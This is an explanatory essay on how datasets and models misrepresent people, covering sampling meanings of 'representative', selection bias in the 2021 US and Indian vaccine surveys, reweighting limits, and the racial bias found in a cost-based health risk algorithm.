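# How datasets and models represent, and misrepresent, people and phenomena

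## What it means for data or a model to represent something

A dataset represents something when people let it stand for that thing, as when officials judge a city's health from a hospital's records. A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns only from the cases in its data and applies them to new cases. Its users then treat its output as standing for something else, such as how ill a particular person is. Even if every record is correct, the dataset as a whole may give a wrong picture of the people its users care about.

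### From a city to a decision

Suppose a city of 500,000 adults has money for nurses to visit 5,000 people at home, and the health department wants to reach the residents in worst health. The department has no register of everyone's health, but it has the records of the city's one large hospital, which treated 60,000 of these adults over the past five years.

The 500,000 adults are the target population, the people the department wants to describe. The 60,000 differ from the rest. Some residents are well and never go, some use a private clinic, and some are ill but can't take a day off work to go.

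Each patient becomes a row in a table. A feature is one recorded item that the model may use, such as age, blood pressure or postcode. The table has no column for pain that a patient did not mention or for the damp in her flat.

The department also needs past examples of the answer it wants. The records don't include "worst health", so staff instead use whether the records show an emergency admission in the following year. That yes or no is the label, the recorded answer that a model learns to reproduce for each case. A man who collapses and is admitted to the next town's hospital gets the label "no", because the department's records don't include that admission.

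Programmers now split the records at random into training data, from which the model learns how features relate to labels, and test data, which they hold back to check it. For each patient the model produces a score, here a probability of emergency admission, which reduces her to a place on one scale. Finally, a rule turns scores into decisions by assigning a nurse to the 5,000 patients with the highest scores. The patient ranked 5,001st does not get one, though her score may be almost the same as the 5,000th patient's, and the 440,000 adults without a hospital record have no score.

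Suppose the test data hold 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had an emergency admission. The model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. Its error rate, the share of all cases it gets wrong, is 13% (40 missed admissions and 90 false alarms). Its true positive rate, the share of real positive cases it detects, is 60%. A model that flagged nobody would have a lower error rate, 10%, but would detect none of the admissions. The model's scores are calibrated if people with the same score have, on average, the same outcome. If 20 in every 100 patients with a score of 0.2 have an emergency admission, in both rich and poor districts, the score is calibrated for both.

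All these figures hold only for cases like the test data. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the accuracy requirements of the EU AI Act, says that test results indicate how well a model will do in use only if the test data resemble what it will meet there. A random split does not ensure this resemblance. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that held-out data are representative of the original dataset, which may be a poor match for the place where people will use the model. The hospital's model could therefore score well on its test and still be useless for the other 440,000.

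### The thing itself and the thing recorded

Health need is a construct, something we want to know but can't observe directly. Emergency admission is an operationalisation of it, something recordable chosen to stand for the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes these terms from the social sciences and argues that many of the harms in the literature on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

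Their simplest example is height. A measurement is the true height plus an error. With an unbiased ruler, the errors fall on both sides of the true height and average out over many measurements. Heights on dating websites also contain errors, but men overstate theirs more often than women do, and by more. Averaging a million profiles would not remove this error, which differs by sex.

Using income as a proxy for socioeconomic status leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so an artist with large savings and few sales is classed as poor. Income itself also has to be defined in a way that can be measured. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system counted the wages that reached a claimant's account within a rolling one-month window. Someone whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit, even though every payment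 was recorded correctly.

Social scientists have a set of tests for whether a measure is valid. Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists have mostly looked at how well a model predicts held-out cases. That check cannot reveal that a label is a poor measure of the concept it stands for, because the held-out cases have the same kind of label as the training cases. If emergency admissions are used to measure need, a model might predict admissions almost perfectly and still rank a city's residents wrongly by need.

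### Several meanings of "representative"

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how people use the phrase "representative sample". They found several meanings, which Chasalow and Levy applied to machine learning, along with the older political sense of "representative".

In one sense, a sample represents a population if it is a miniature of it, so that if 12% of a city's adults are over 75, so are 12% of the sample. Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who proposed sampling to his international colleagues in 1895, compared sample and population to a small and a large barrel with the same contents. This overstates how alike the two can be. A sample can match the population on a few characteristics that someone has already counted, but no finite sample can match it on all characteristics and their combinations.

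According to Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, Kiær also thought a good sample should come from a procedure that leaves no room for the sampler's preferences. Kruskal and Mosteller call this the absence of selective forces, and drawing names by lot is the standard way to achieve it. Hospital records don't meet this standard, since illness, distance and money all affect who becomes a patient. But even a fair procedure does not guarantee a miniature of the population. The US National Comorbidity Survey, a large psychiatric survey that came about as close to random selection as is feasible, ended up with 47.5% men in a country where the figure was 49.1%, so its researchers gave the men's answers extra weight. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper, still the basis of most survey practice, applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. For Neyman,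 a method is representative if it lets the statistician state ranges that miss the true value no more often than a rate chosen in advance, whatever the population looks like.

People also call a single case representative when they find it typical. Robert and Helen Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 study *Middletown* because they wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". But they also looked for a city with few Black and foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Their idea of a typical town partly reflected what they wanted the country to be.

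Coverage, by contrast, requires the sample to include every relevant kind of case, in whatever proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare it to Noah's Ark. Two of every animal would cover every species but wouldn't show how common each one is.

In politics, a representative speaks for others, and resembling them is only one reason to be given that role. Chasalow and Levy give the example of American crop reporters. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local harvest, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These men were useful because they were unlike the average farmer. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, officials began asking farmers to report only on their own farms, so it began to matter whether the reporters resembled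 other farmers. Probability sampling eventually dealt with this problem, but it ended the long relationships through which farmers had helped make the statistics.

Sometimes "representative" is only a word of praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and found ten that asserted representativeness without justifying it. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) doubted on his blog that any formal definition exists and wrote that representativeness "depends on the use to which the sample would be put". That seems right, and it matters in practice because two of the meanings require incompatible ways of assembling a dataset.

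### Ten places or two hundred

Suppose a group makes up 1% of a city's population, and a sample includes 1,000 residents. A proportional sample would include 10 people from the group, but a sampler who wants coverage might include 200. Suppose also that a disease affects 30% of the group and 10% of everyone else, so the true rate for the city is 10.2%.

| | Proportional matching | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
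| Places for the group | 10 | 200 |
| Expected cases within the group | 3 | 60 |
| Rough margin of error on the group's rate | ±28 points | ±6 points |
| City's rate, read straight off the sample | 10.2% | 14% |

Three cases are too few to learn from or to test on. Sixty are workable, but the sample now overstates the disease in the city by more than a third. In a survey this conflict is mild, because statisticians can weight the answers. If they count each member of the group as a twentieth of a person and everyone else as about 1.24, the estimate returns to 10.2%. One sampling statistician replied to Gelman that a deliberately disproportionate sample can give more precise estimates than a proportionate one, and asked whether it would be fair to call it unrepresentative. Weighting helps less when the aim is to train a model. A simple model trained with the weights goes back to fitting the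 other 99%, while one trained without them learns from data in which the group is 20 times as common as it is in the city.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the trade-off on US census data. They trained simple regression models on samples of 31,306 people to predict Californians' incomes. Some samples were miniatures by age, sex and race. Others favoured people with uncommon combinations of characteristics, which is one way to get coverage. Native Americans were 0.9% of the Californian data.

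The coverage model did worse on average when tested on other Californians, with a squared error about 5% higher than the miniature's. But its predicted incomes for White and Native American people were closer together, with a gap of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the miniature. A smaller gap alone is weak evidence of fairness, since groups with different real incomes should get different predictions. However, a measure that allows for real income was also lower, at 0.0010 compared with 0.0017. When the pair applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of the 50 places, by 4% on average. They caution that this kind of sampling finds a minority only if its members stand out in the recorded features.

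The kind of representative data needed depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know how many people in a city have diabetes needs a miniature of the population, or a random sample with known weights. A model whose users want the smallest average error on the population it came from needs the same kind of data, although that average mostly describes the majority. A model that has to work for every group, or in a place unlike the one that supplied its data, needs coverage. Test data may need both the target population's mix, to estimate overall performance, and enough members of each group to estimate performance separately.

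A dataset's proportions can suit one purpose but not another, as in skin-cancer detection. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) examined HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin-lesion images from Austria and Australia with about twenty images of lighter skin for each one of darker skin. Melanoma is about 22 times as common in lighter-skinned people, so the collection may well mirror the patients it came from. The team trained five standard image classifiers on it and tested them on 167 images from Bogotá. All five had a lower true positive rate for malignant lesions on darker skin. The test set is small, and the five results are not independent because the models shared the same training and test images. The comparison also does not isolate the scarcity of darker-skin images as the cause. Even so, the results show that matching proportions did not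 deliver equal performance.

Most dataset makers already lean towards coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found this idea in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and the miniature in 14%. The EU AI Act is less definite. Its Recital 67, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for data that are "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose, so developers must work out which meaning that purpose requires. Europe's aviation safety agency treats the two as separate requirements. Under the planned rules that *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies, developers must show that their test data span the whole range of operating conditions and also follow a prescribed distribution across that range.

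### Harm in what people get, harm in how they appear

Data or models that misdescribe a group can cause two kinds of harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the distinction, which Solon Barocas and others had drawn in 2017. Allocational harm occurs when people in a group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, such as a job, a loan or, in the invented city, a nurse's visit. Representational harm lies in how a system depicts or describes a group, and so in what others come to believe about it. For example, some image-tagging systems put the tag "nurse" on pictures of female doctors. The woman in the picture may lose nothing, but in Katzman and colleagues' view the tag harms the standing of women as a group.

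Accurate tags can still cause this kind of harm. Some image-tagging systems tend to tag pictures of men with words for professions and pictures of women with words for appearance. Even if each tag is accurate, the pattern portrays men and women differently.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "harm" sometimes for what a system produces and sometimes for what follows in the world. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as kinds of output, and reserve "harm" for the effect of entrenching a damaging social hierarchy. This distinction is useful for measurement because counting stereotyped sentences in a system's output doesn't show whether readers came to believe them.

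*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that representational harms often lead to allocational ones, a link that long predates machine learning. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black applicants the same rate as white applicants for two-thirds of the standard benefit. They cited the 1870 census and other data showing higher mortality among Black Americans, and claimed that the difference was permanent. Portraying Black Americans as permanently frail was a representational harm, and it served to justify the allocational harm of a smaller benefit. According to Chasalow and Levy, campaigners did little to dispute the figures. They argued that data from the era of slavery could not represent Black Americans' future in freedom, and that Black applicants had a right to equal terms regardless of the data. Starting in 1884, they won anti-discrimination laws in several Northern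 states.

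## Who is missing from the data, and why size does not cure it

The invented city's hospital had records for 60,000 adults and none for the other 440,000. Another ten years of records would add patients, but not people who never go to hospital. Their absence matters if it is related to their health. Selection bias is the error that occurs when whatever determines who enters the data is related to what someone wants to measure.

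### How people drop out

In early 2021, two very large surveys asked Americans whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The US Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse Survey, and Carnegie Mellon University ran the other with Facebook. Both surveys invited people at random but still lost people at several stages.

The Census Bureau sent its invitations by text message and email, but it had a mobile number or email address for only about 80% of the country's home addresses, according to Andridge (2023), *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine*. Nobody at the other 20% could take part. Facebook could invite only people who had used it in the past month. Refusal removed far more people than lack of access did. Between 6.6% and 7.8% of the Census Bureau's sample responded, and about 1% of invited Facebook users answered on a typical day. *Leveraging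 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* lists English, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Vietnamese, French and Chinese among the languages of the Facebook questionnaire, and people who read none of its languages could not answer it.

People who compile data also leave some people out on purpose. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) describes cut-off sampling, in which statisticians exclude every unit above or below some threshold. Exclusions can also be set by law. The wage records that American states keep for unemployment insurance cover more than 90% of the workforce but no federal employers, according to *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018). Sometimes an earlier decision prevents the outcome from being observed, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned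 down would have repaid.

Web data leave out some countries and languages far more than others. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that active Facebook users in 2021 amounted to 87% of adults in the United States and 40% in India. About 76% of the Indian users were men (compared with 52% of Indian adults) and 76% had a college education (compared with 13%). A study that used Indian Facebook posts to measure Indian opinion would therefore mostly measure the opinions of educated men.

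Web text is just as uneven. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies much of the training data for language models. In its 2024 and 2025 collections, English was the main language of more than 40% of pages. Hindi, which has roughly 600 million speakers, was the main language of about 0.2%. An archive ten times as large, collected in the same way, would have about the same proportions.

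### What a large sample is worth

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, used a few lines of algebra to work out how much error such absences cause in an average. Each adult in the population has two numbers, Y and R. Y is what someone wants to know about the person, here 1 if they are vaccinated and 0 if they aren't. R is 1 if the data include the person and 0 if they don't. The average of R is then f, the share of the population that the data include.

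1. Multiplying R by Y keeps the Y of everyone in the data and turns the rest into zeros. The average Y in the data is therefore average(R × Y) / f.
2. The error is that figure minus the true average, or [average(R × Y) − f × average(Y)] / f.
3. Because f is the average of R, the part in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, a measure of how far the two go up and down together. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.
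4. R can only be 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f).

The result is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the quantity of interest, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. The derivation does not require random sampling, so the equation is exact for any dataset whose recorded values are true.

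Suppose 250,000 of 255 million adults respond to a survey, half of all adults have had the vaccine (so σ is 0.5), and ρ is 0.005. Then (1 − f)/f is 1,019, and its square root is about 31.9. The error is 0.005 × 31.9 × 0.5, or about 8 percentage points, so the survey estimate is about 58% instead of 50%.

A correlation of 0.005 can reflect a large relative difference in response rates, because it is small mainly when hardly anybody responds. In the example, 114 of every 100,000 vaccinated adults answer, compared with 82 of every 100,000 unvaccinated adults, so vaccinated people are 38% more likely to answer. Meng estimated a correlation of about -0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey of the 2016 election.

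A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which equals 8 points when n is 39. The 250,000 responses are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 39 people, and statisticians call 39 the effective sample size. The standard margin of error, which assumes random selection, would be ±0.2 points and would give a reader no reason to doubt the 58%.

Random selection works so well because it keeps ρ to around 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For 255 million adults that is about 0.00006, and 0.005 is 80 times as large. A town of 25,500 adults with the same correlation and the same share responding would have 25 respondents and the same 8-point error. Nobody would notice that error, because 25 randomly chosen people would typically be wrong by 10 points anyway. In the national survey, the random error shrinks to 0.1 points but the 8-point error remains. Meng therefore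 warns that the more biased data we have, the more confident we become in a wrong answer.

Size does help when the data include nearly everyone, because (1 − f)/f then approaches zero. But with a correlation of 0.05, records of half of America's 230 million voters are worth at most 400 randomly chosen ones. Meng compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to administrative records covering 80% of the population. The records give a more accurate average unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records covered only 50% of the population, that factor would fall to 13, and Meng would no longer be confident in them.

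### The vaccine surveys against the official count

Calculating ρ requires the true average, which is normally unknown. The vaccine surveys were a rare exception because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared both big surveys and a much smaller one, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with that count. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gives members without internet access a tablet and a connection. The table also includes Yang and colleagues' effective sample size for the small survey.

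| Survey | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points too high | under 10 (April) |
| Household Pulse | about 75,000 a round | 14 points too high | under 750 (May) |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a round | 4 points too high | 138 to 980 (February to May) |

The small survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the official figure. The CDC's figure also has errors, but Bradley and colleagues' conclusions held when they allowed for it to be wrong by 5% or 10%.

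Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied for the Carnegie Mellon group that ran the Facebook survey. They accepted that it overstated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places. A constant error does not affect the estimated change from one week to the next. They also disputed the claim that the survey ranked the states badly. In late March most adults were not yet eligible and vaccination rates were similarly low in all states, so even a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well as the survey did. By early May the survey's ranking agreed closely with the official one. They added that Meng's equation assumes truthful answers, so some of the apparent selection may come from people falsely claiming to be vaccinated.

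Bradley and colleagues objected that the error had grown from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

The later study by Yang and colleagues largely supports the survey's designers on short-term change. They calculate that the Facebook survey was typically as accurate as a random sample of 15 people for estimating the level of vaccination, but as accurate as one of about 10,000 for estimating the change from one week to the next. The weekly changes were typically off by only 0.7 points, but over three months errors of that size add up to about nine points, which is why the level went so wrong. The same data can therefore be good enough to show that vaccination sped up last week but useless for estimating how many people remain unvaccinated.

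Yang and colleagues also repeated the test in India, where the Facebook survey collected about 25,000 responses a week. It overstated vaccination by 37 points on average, and each week's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people, which started from a random sample, still overstated vaccination by 14 points and was equivalent to a random sample of about nine. A small survey with a random design can therefore also be inaccurate. Only about 55% of the people approached for the telephone survey responded, and weighting did not correct for the absence of the others.

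### Reweighting and its limits

All these surveys had already tried to correct for missing people by reweighting. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In this invented survey of 1,000 people, graduates are heavily over-represented:

| | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Vaccinated, among respondents | Vaccinated, in the whole group |
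|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% | 40% |
| Degree | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 80% | 75% |

Without weights, the survey's estimate of the share vaccinated is 74% (20% × 50 + 80% × 80). With weights, it is 62% (60% × 50 + 40% × 80). The true share, from the last column, is 54%. Reweighting removed the error from having too many graduates. It could not remove the rest, because vaccinated people in each group were more willing to respond, and the survey has no data on that willingness.

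Household Pulse underrepresented people with no education beyond high school, who were 14% of its respondents but 39% of American adults. Weighting raised their share to 39% and also corrected for race, but the survey's estimate in late May was still more than ten points too high. The Facebook survey did not weight by education. To see how much this mattered, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos data by age and gender only, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The small survey's estimate became 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the difference between the two therefore came from who was in the samples before weighting.

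Andridge thinks it plausible that people opposed to vaccines were less willing to fill in a survey about the pandemic, particularly one from the government. Weighting by age, race or education does not fully correct for that, so she estimates how large the error could be. She uses the recorded characteristics to predict each respondent's vaccination status, then compares the respondents' average prediction with the average for the whole population. The gap measures how much the respondents differ from the population in the characteristics the survey recorded.

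She then varies an assumption about why people respond. At one extreme, response depends only on the recorded characteristics, and the correction is the gap multiplied by the correlation between prediction and vaccination. At the other, it depends only on vaccination, and the correction is the gap divided by that correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the correction ranges from half the gap to twice the gap. If the characteristics predict vaccination poorly, the range becomes very wide, as it should. For the two big surveys, the method correctly showed that the estimates were too high and gave useful bounds on the error. It needed only census figures, so survey staff could have used it at the time.

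Reweighting also fails when a group has no members in the sample, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. Survey theory therefore requires every member of the population to have some chance of selection. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* notes that a web survey breaks this condition when it cannot reach households without internet access. Statisticians can merge the missing group with a similar one, but then they are assuming the missing group's answers instead of measuring them. The alternative is to recruit the missing people. One round of the Axios-Ipsos survey included 21 people who had been given internet access by Ipsos, and leaving them out raised the survey's estimate of vaccination by half a point.

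Very small groups are nearly as difficult. In the invented survey, the weights already cut the effective sample from 1,000 to 500, because a few people with large weights strongly influence the result. Every extra characteristic divides the sample into smaller cells. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a 2020 attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. The researchers could balance one characteristic at a time, such as race or gender, but there were too few images to balance combinations of the two.

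Even a recorded characteristic can be wrong. The Indian Facebook survey used weights for gender, yet its weighted sample was 66% male in a country where men are 52% of adults. Facebook calculated the weights from users' profiles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gender on a profile often differed from the one the respondent reported, because Indians often share phones and accounts, and some deliberately give a different gender on Facebook.

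### Bounds and sampling designs for machine learning

A hospital that builds a prediction model needs to know how often the model will be wrong about people who were not in its training data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives the example of a widely used American model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems, and critics later found that it worked poorly elsewhere.

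Their method estimates a worst case for the model's average error in the target population. It assumes that developers know some of the causes of selection, such as age and insurance, and have census-style data on them. For the other recorded variables, they need only the population's average and spread. The method first reweights patients by the known causes. It then looks for further causes among the hospital's other variables by finding which ones it must also adjust to match the population's averages. Because nobody knows how these further causes combine with the other variables in the population, the method pessimistically gives each patient extra weight, as if the whole population had the values of those causes that make patients like this one most common. The worst-case estimate is the model's average error under these weights.

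Liu and colleagues tested this on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme. They simulated the kind of selection that affects hospital records, trained models on the selected patients and checked them on everyone. The bound was at least as high as the true error in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for ordinary reweighting by the known causes of selection. Reweighting therefore understated the error in nearly a fifth of tests. The bound was also close enough to the true error to be useful.

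In a more realistic test, models trained at a Boston hospital predicted high blood pressure and diabetes among All of Us participants, and the method's estimates were close to the models' real errors. But All of Us participants are volunteers, so they are an imperfect stand-in for the country. The method also requires that the hospital recorded the causes of selection and that its patients include every kind of person in the population. When samples were small or selection was strong, the bound could be too low.

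Developers who can choose their training data can avoid part of the problem by sampling at random. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) starts with a random sample from a complete list of the population and splits it at random into training and test sets. Because the dataset is a random sample, the model's average error on the test cases is an unbiased estimate of its average error on everyone not sampled. Developers can subtract that error from the predictions to get an unbiased estimate of the total, even if the model is poor.

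Zhang and colleagues tried this on 10,000 satellite images, using random samples of 200 to estimate what share showed coffee fields. With one set of image features, a simple model's estimate was on average 1.8 percentage points too low before correction and 0.1 points too low after. The correction also lowered the model's accuracy on individual images from 94.4% to 92.2%, though with better-chosen features accuracy hardly changed. A statistics office that needs the total would accept the lower accuracy, but a farmer who wants the right answer for one field might not.

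This approach works best for land, businesses and official registers, because people can refuse to take part and few lists of people are complete. Good samples of people do exist. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, for example, selects participants with known probabilities and publishes the weights. But in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that developers who train models on such surveys often ignore the weights and the sampling design, which biases the models' estimates and makes them look more certain than they are. They propose a nine-step guideline for using this information when training a model, splitting the data and measuring performance.

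## Costs, sensor readings and other proxies for what matters

Even if the invented city's health department had records for all 500,000 adults, the model would still predict emergency admissions, because nobody recorded health need itself. Emergency admission is a proxy target, a recorded quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the construct, which here is health need.

Most such quantities exist because an organisation needed them for something else. Insurers record what each patient's care costs because they have to pay the bills. Cost is therefore available for every patient in a single unit, which makes it an attractive label even for people who are interested in health. Similarly, a firm that wants to hire good employees might measure quality by a person's average salary over the last three years. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, uses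 this example to show how a convenient measure can reproduce an existing unfairness in new decisions. If women earn less than men for the same work, the firm's model will learn to rate women as worse employees.

### Eight tests of a measure

Jacobs and Wallach brought together one test of reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results) and seven of validity (whether it measures the right thing), and applied them to algorithms.

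| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measure give the same result at another time, if the thing itself has not changed? |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct that researchers have already validated? |
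| Discriminant validity | Does it vary with other constructs only as much as they are really related? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict other things that should go with the construct but are not part of the measure? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure, and is that acceptable? |

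Many American school districts have rated teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for good teaching. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the measure looks unreliable. Sarah Wysocki received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, which counts against the measure's convergent validity. One widely used model consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white or poorer pupils. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these scores reflected wider inequalities, a problem of discriminant validity, than that better teachers avoided those schools. Value-added scores also raise concerns about consequential validity, because districts used them to decide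 which teachers to keep, and this encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. They also warn that agreement between measures can be misleading. Two risk scores that both use arrests to measure crime will tend to agree, even if neither is valid.

### A health score that predicted spending

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools. Outside researchers can rarely examine how such products work, but this team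 had the software's inputs, scores and prediction target, along with the patients' later medical records.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score for each year based on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

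At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Those counts include only illnesses that a doctor had diagnosed, so the team also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients. Using earlier research, the team calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

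The score predicted medical costs for the following year and was roughly calibrated by race. At the median score, costs that year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the scores against costs would have found little wrong.

The error came from using cost as a proxy for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Even among those with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. Accurate predictions of cost would therefore understate Black patients' illness. This is label bias, in which labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. The overall averages hid it because Black patients were so much sicker that their care cost more on average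 ($8,442 compared with $7,540 for White patients). The system still spent less on them at any given level of illness.

All these patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport, child care or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also list discrimination, doctors' misperceptions of Black patients' pain, and distrust that some studies trace to past medical abuses. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with poor access to routine care.

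To estimate how many people this affected, the team simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model is unlikely to achieve the whole change, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

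### What a different label changed

The team then trained three models on the same hospital's data, again without race, and varied only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among those held back from training.

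| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group and reduced the share of costs captured from 16.5% to 12.1%. A developer who looked only at the performance figures would not have seen the change in racial makeup, and might have thought the choice of label unimportant.

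Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected for the original score's flaws, but they corrected very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. In simulations, choosing randomly among patients with similar scores gave 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score gave 26.9%. Doctors therefore achieved about a tenth of the change possible without altering the score. The simulations could not include every practical reason for enrolling or passing over a patient, but it would be unwise to count on human review to make up for a bad target.

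Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the company to bring better labels into a future version of the product. The experiment shows that developers could remove most of this bias without any special fairness technique if they had better labels.

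### The cost score under the tests

As a measure of health need, cost does well on the first tests in Jacobs and Wallach's list. Adding up the same claims twice gives the same total, and the scores look plausible because sicker people usually do cost more. The first problem is content validity. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, a patient's costs reflect access to care as well as health, so cost measures more than need.

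A check of convergent validity might have missed this. Obermeyer and colleagues report that predictions based on their three labels were highly correlated across all patients, but an overall correlation can be high even when the error is large for a group that makes up 12% of the data.

On discriminant validity, Jacobs and Wallach find it surprising that only 18% of the patients identified for the programme were Black, given how much worse Black Americans' health is. That figure alone is weak evidence that the measure had picked up race, because Black patients were only 12% of the sample and so were over-represented in the programme. The $1,801 difference between equally ill patients is much better evidence.

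The score clearly lacks predictive validity, since Black and White patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. Its hypothesis validity is also poor. In this sample, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2, but their average scores were at the 52nd and 50th percentiles, respectively. Someone using the score to study health inequality would have concluded that there was hardly any. Because the score was used, sicker Black patients lost places to healthier White ones.

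### Was cost a reasonable target?

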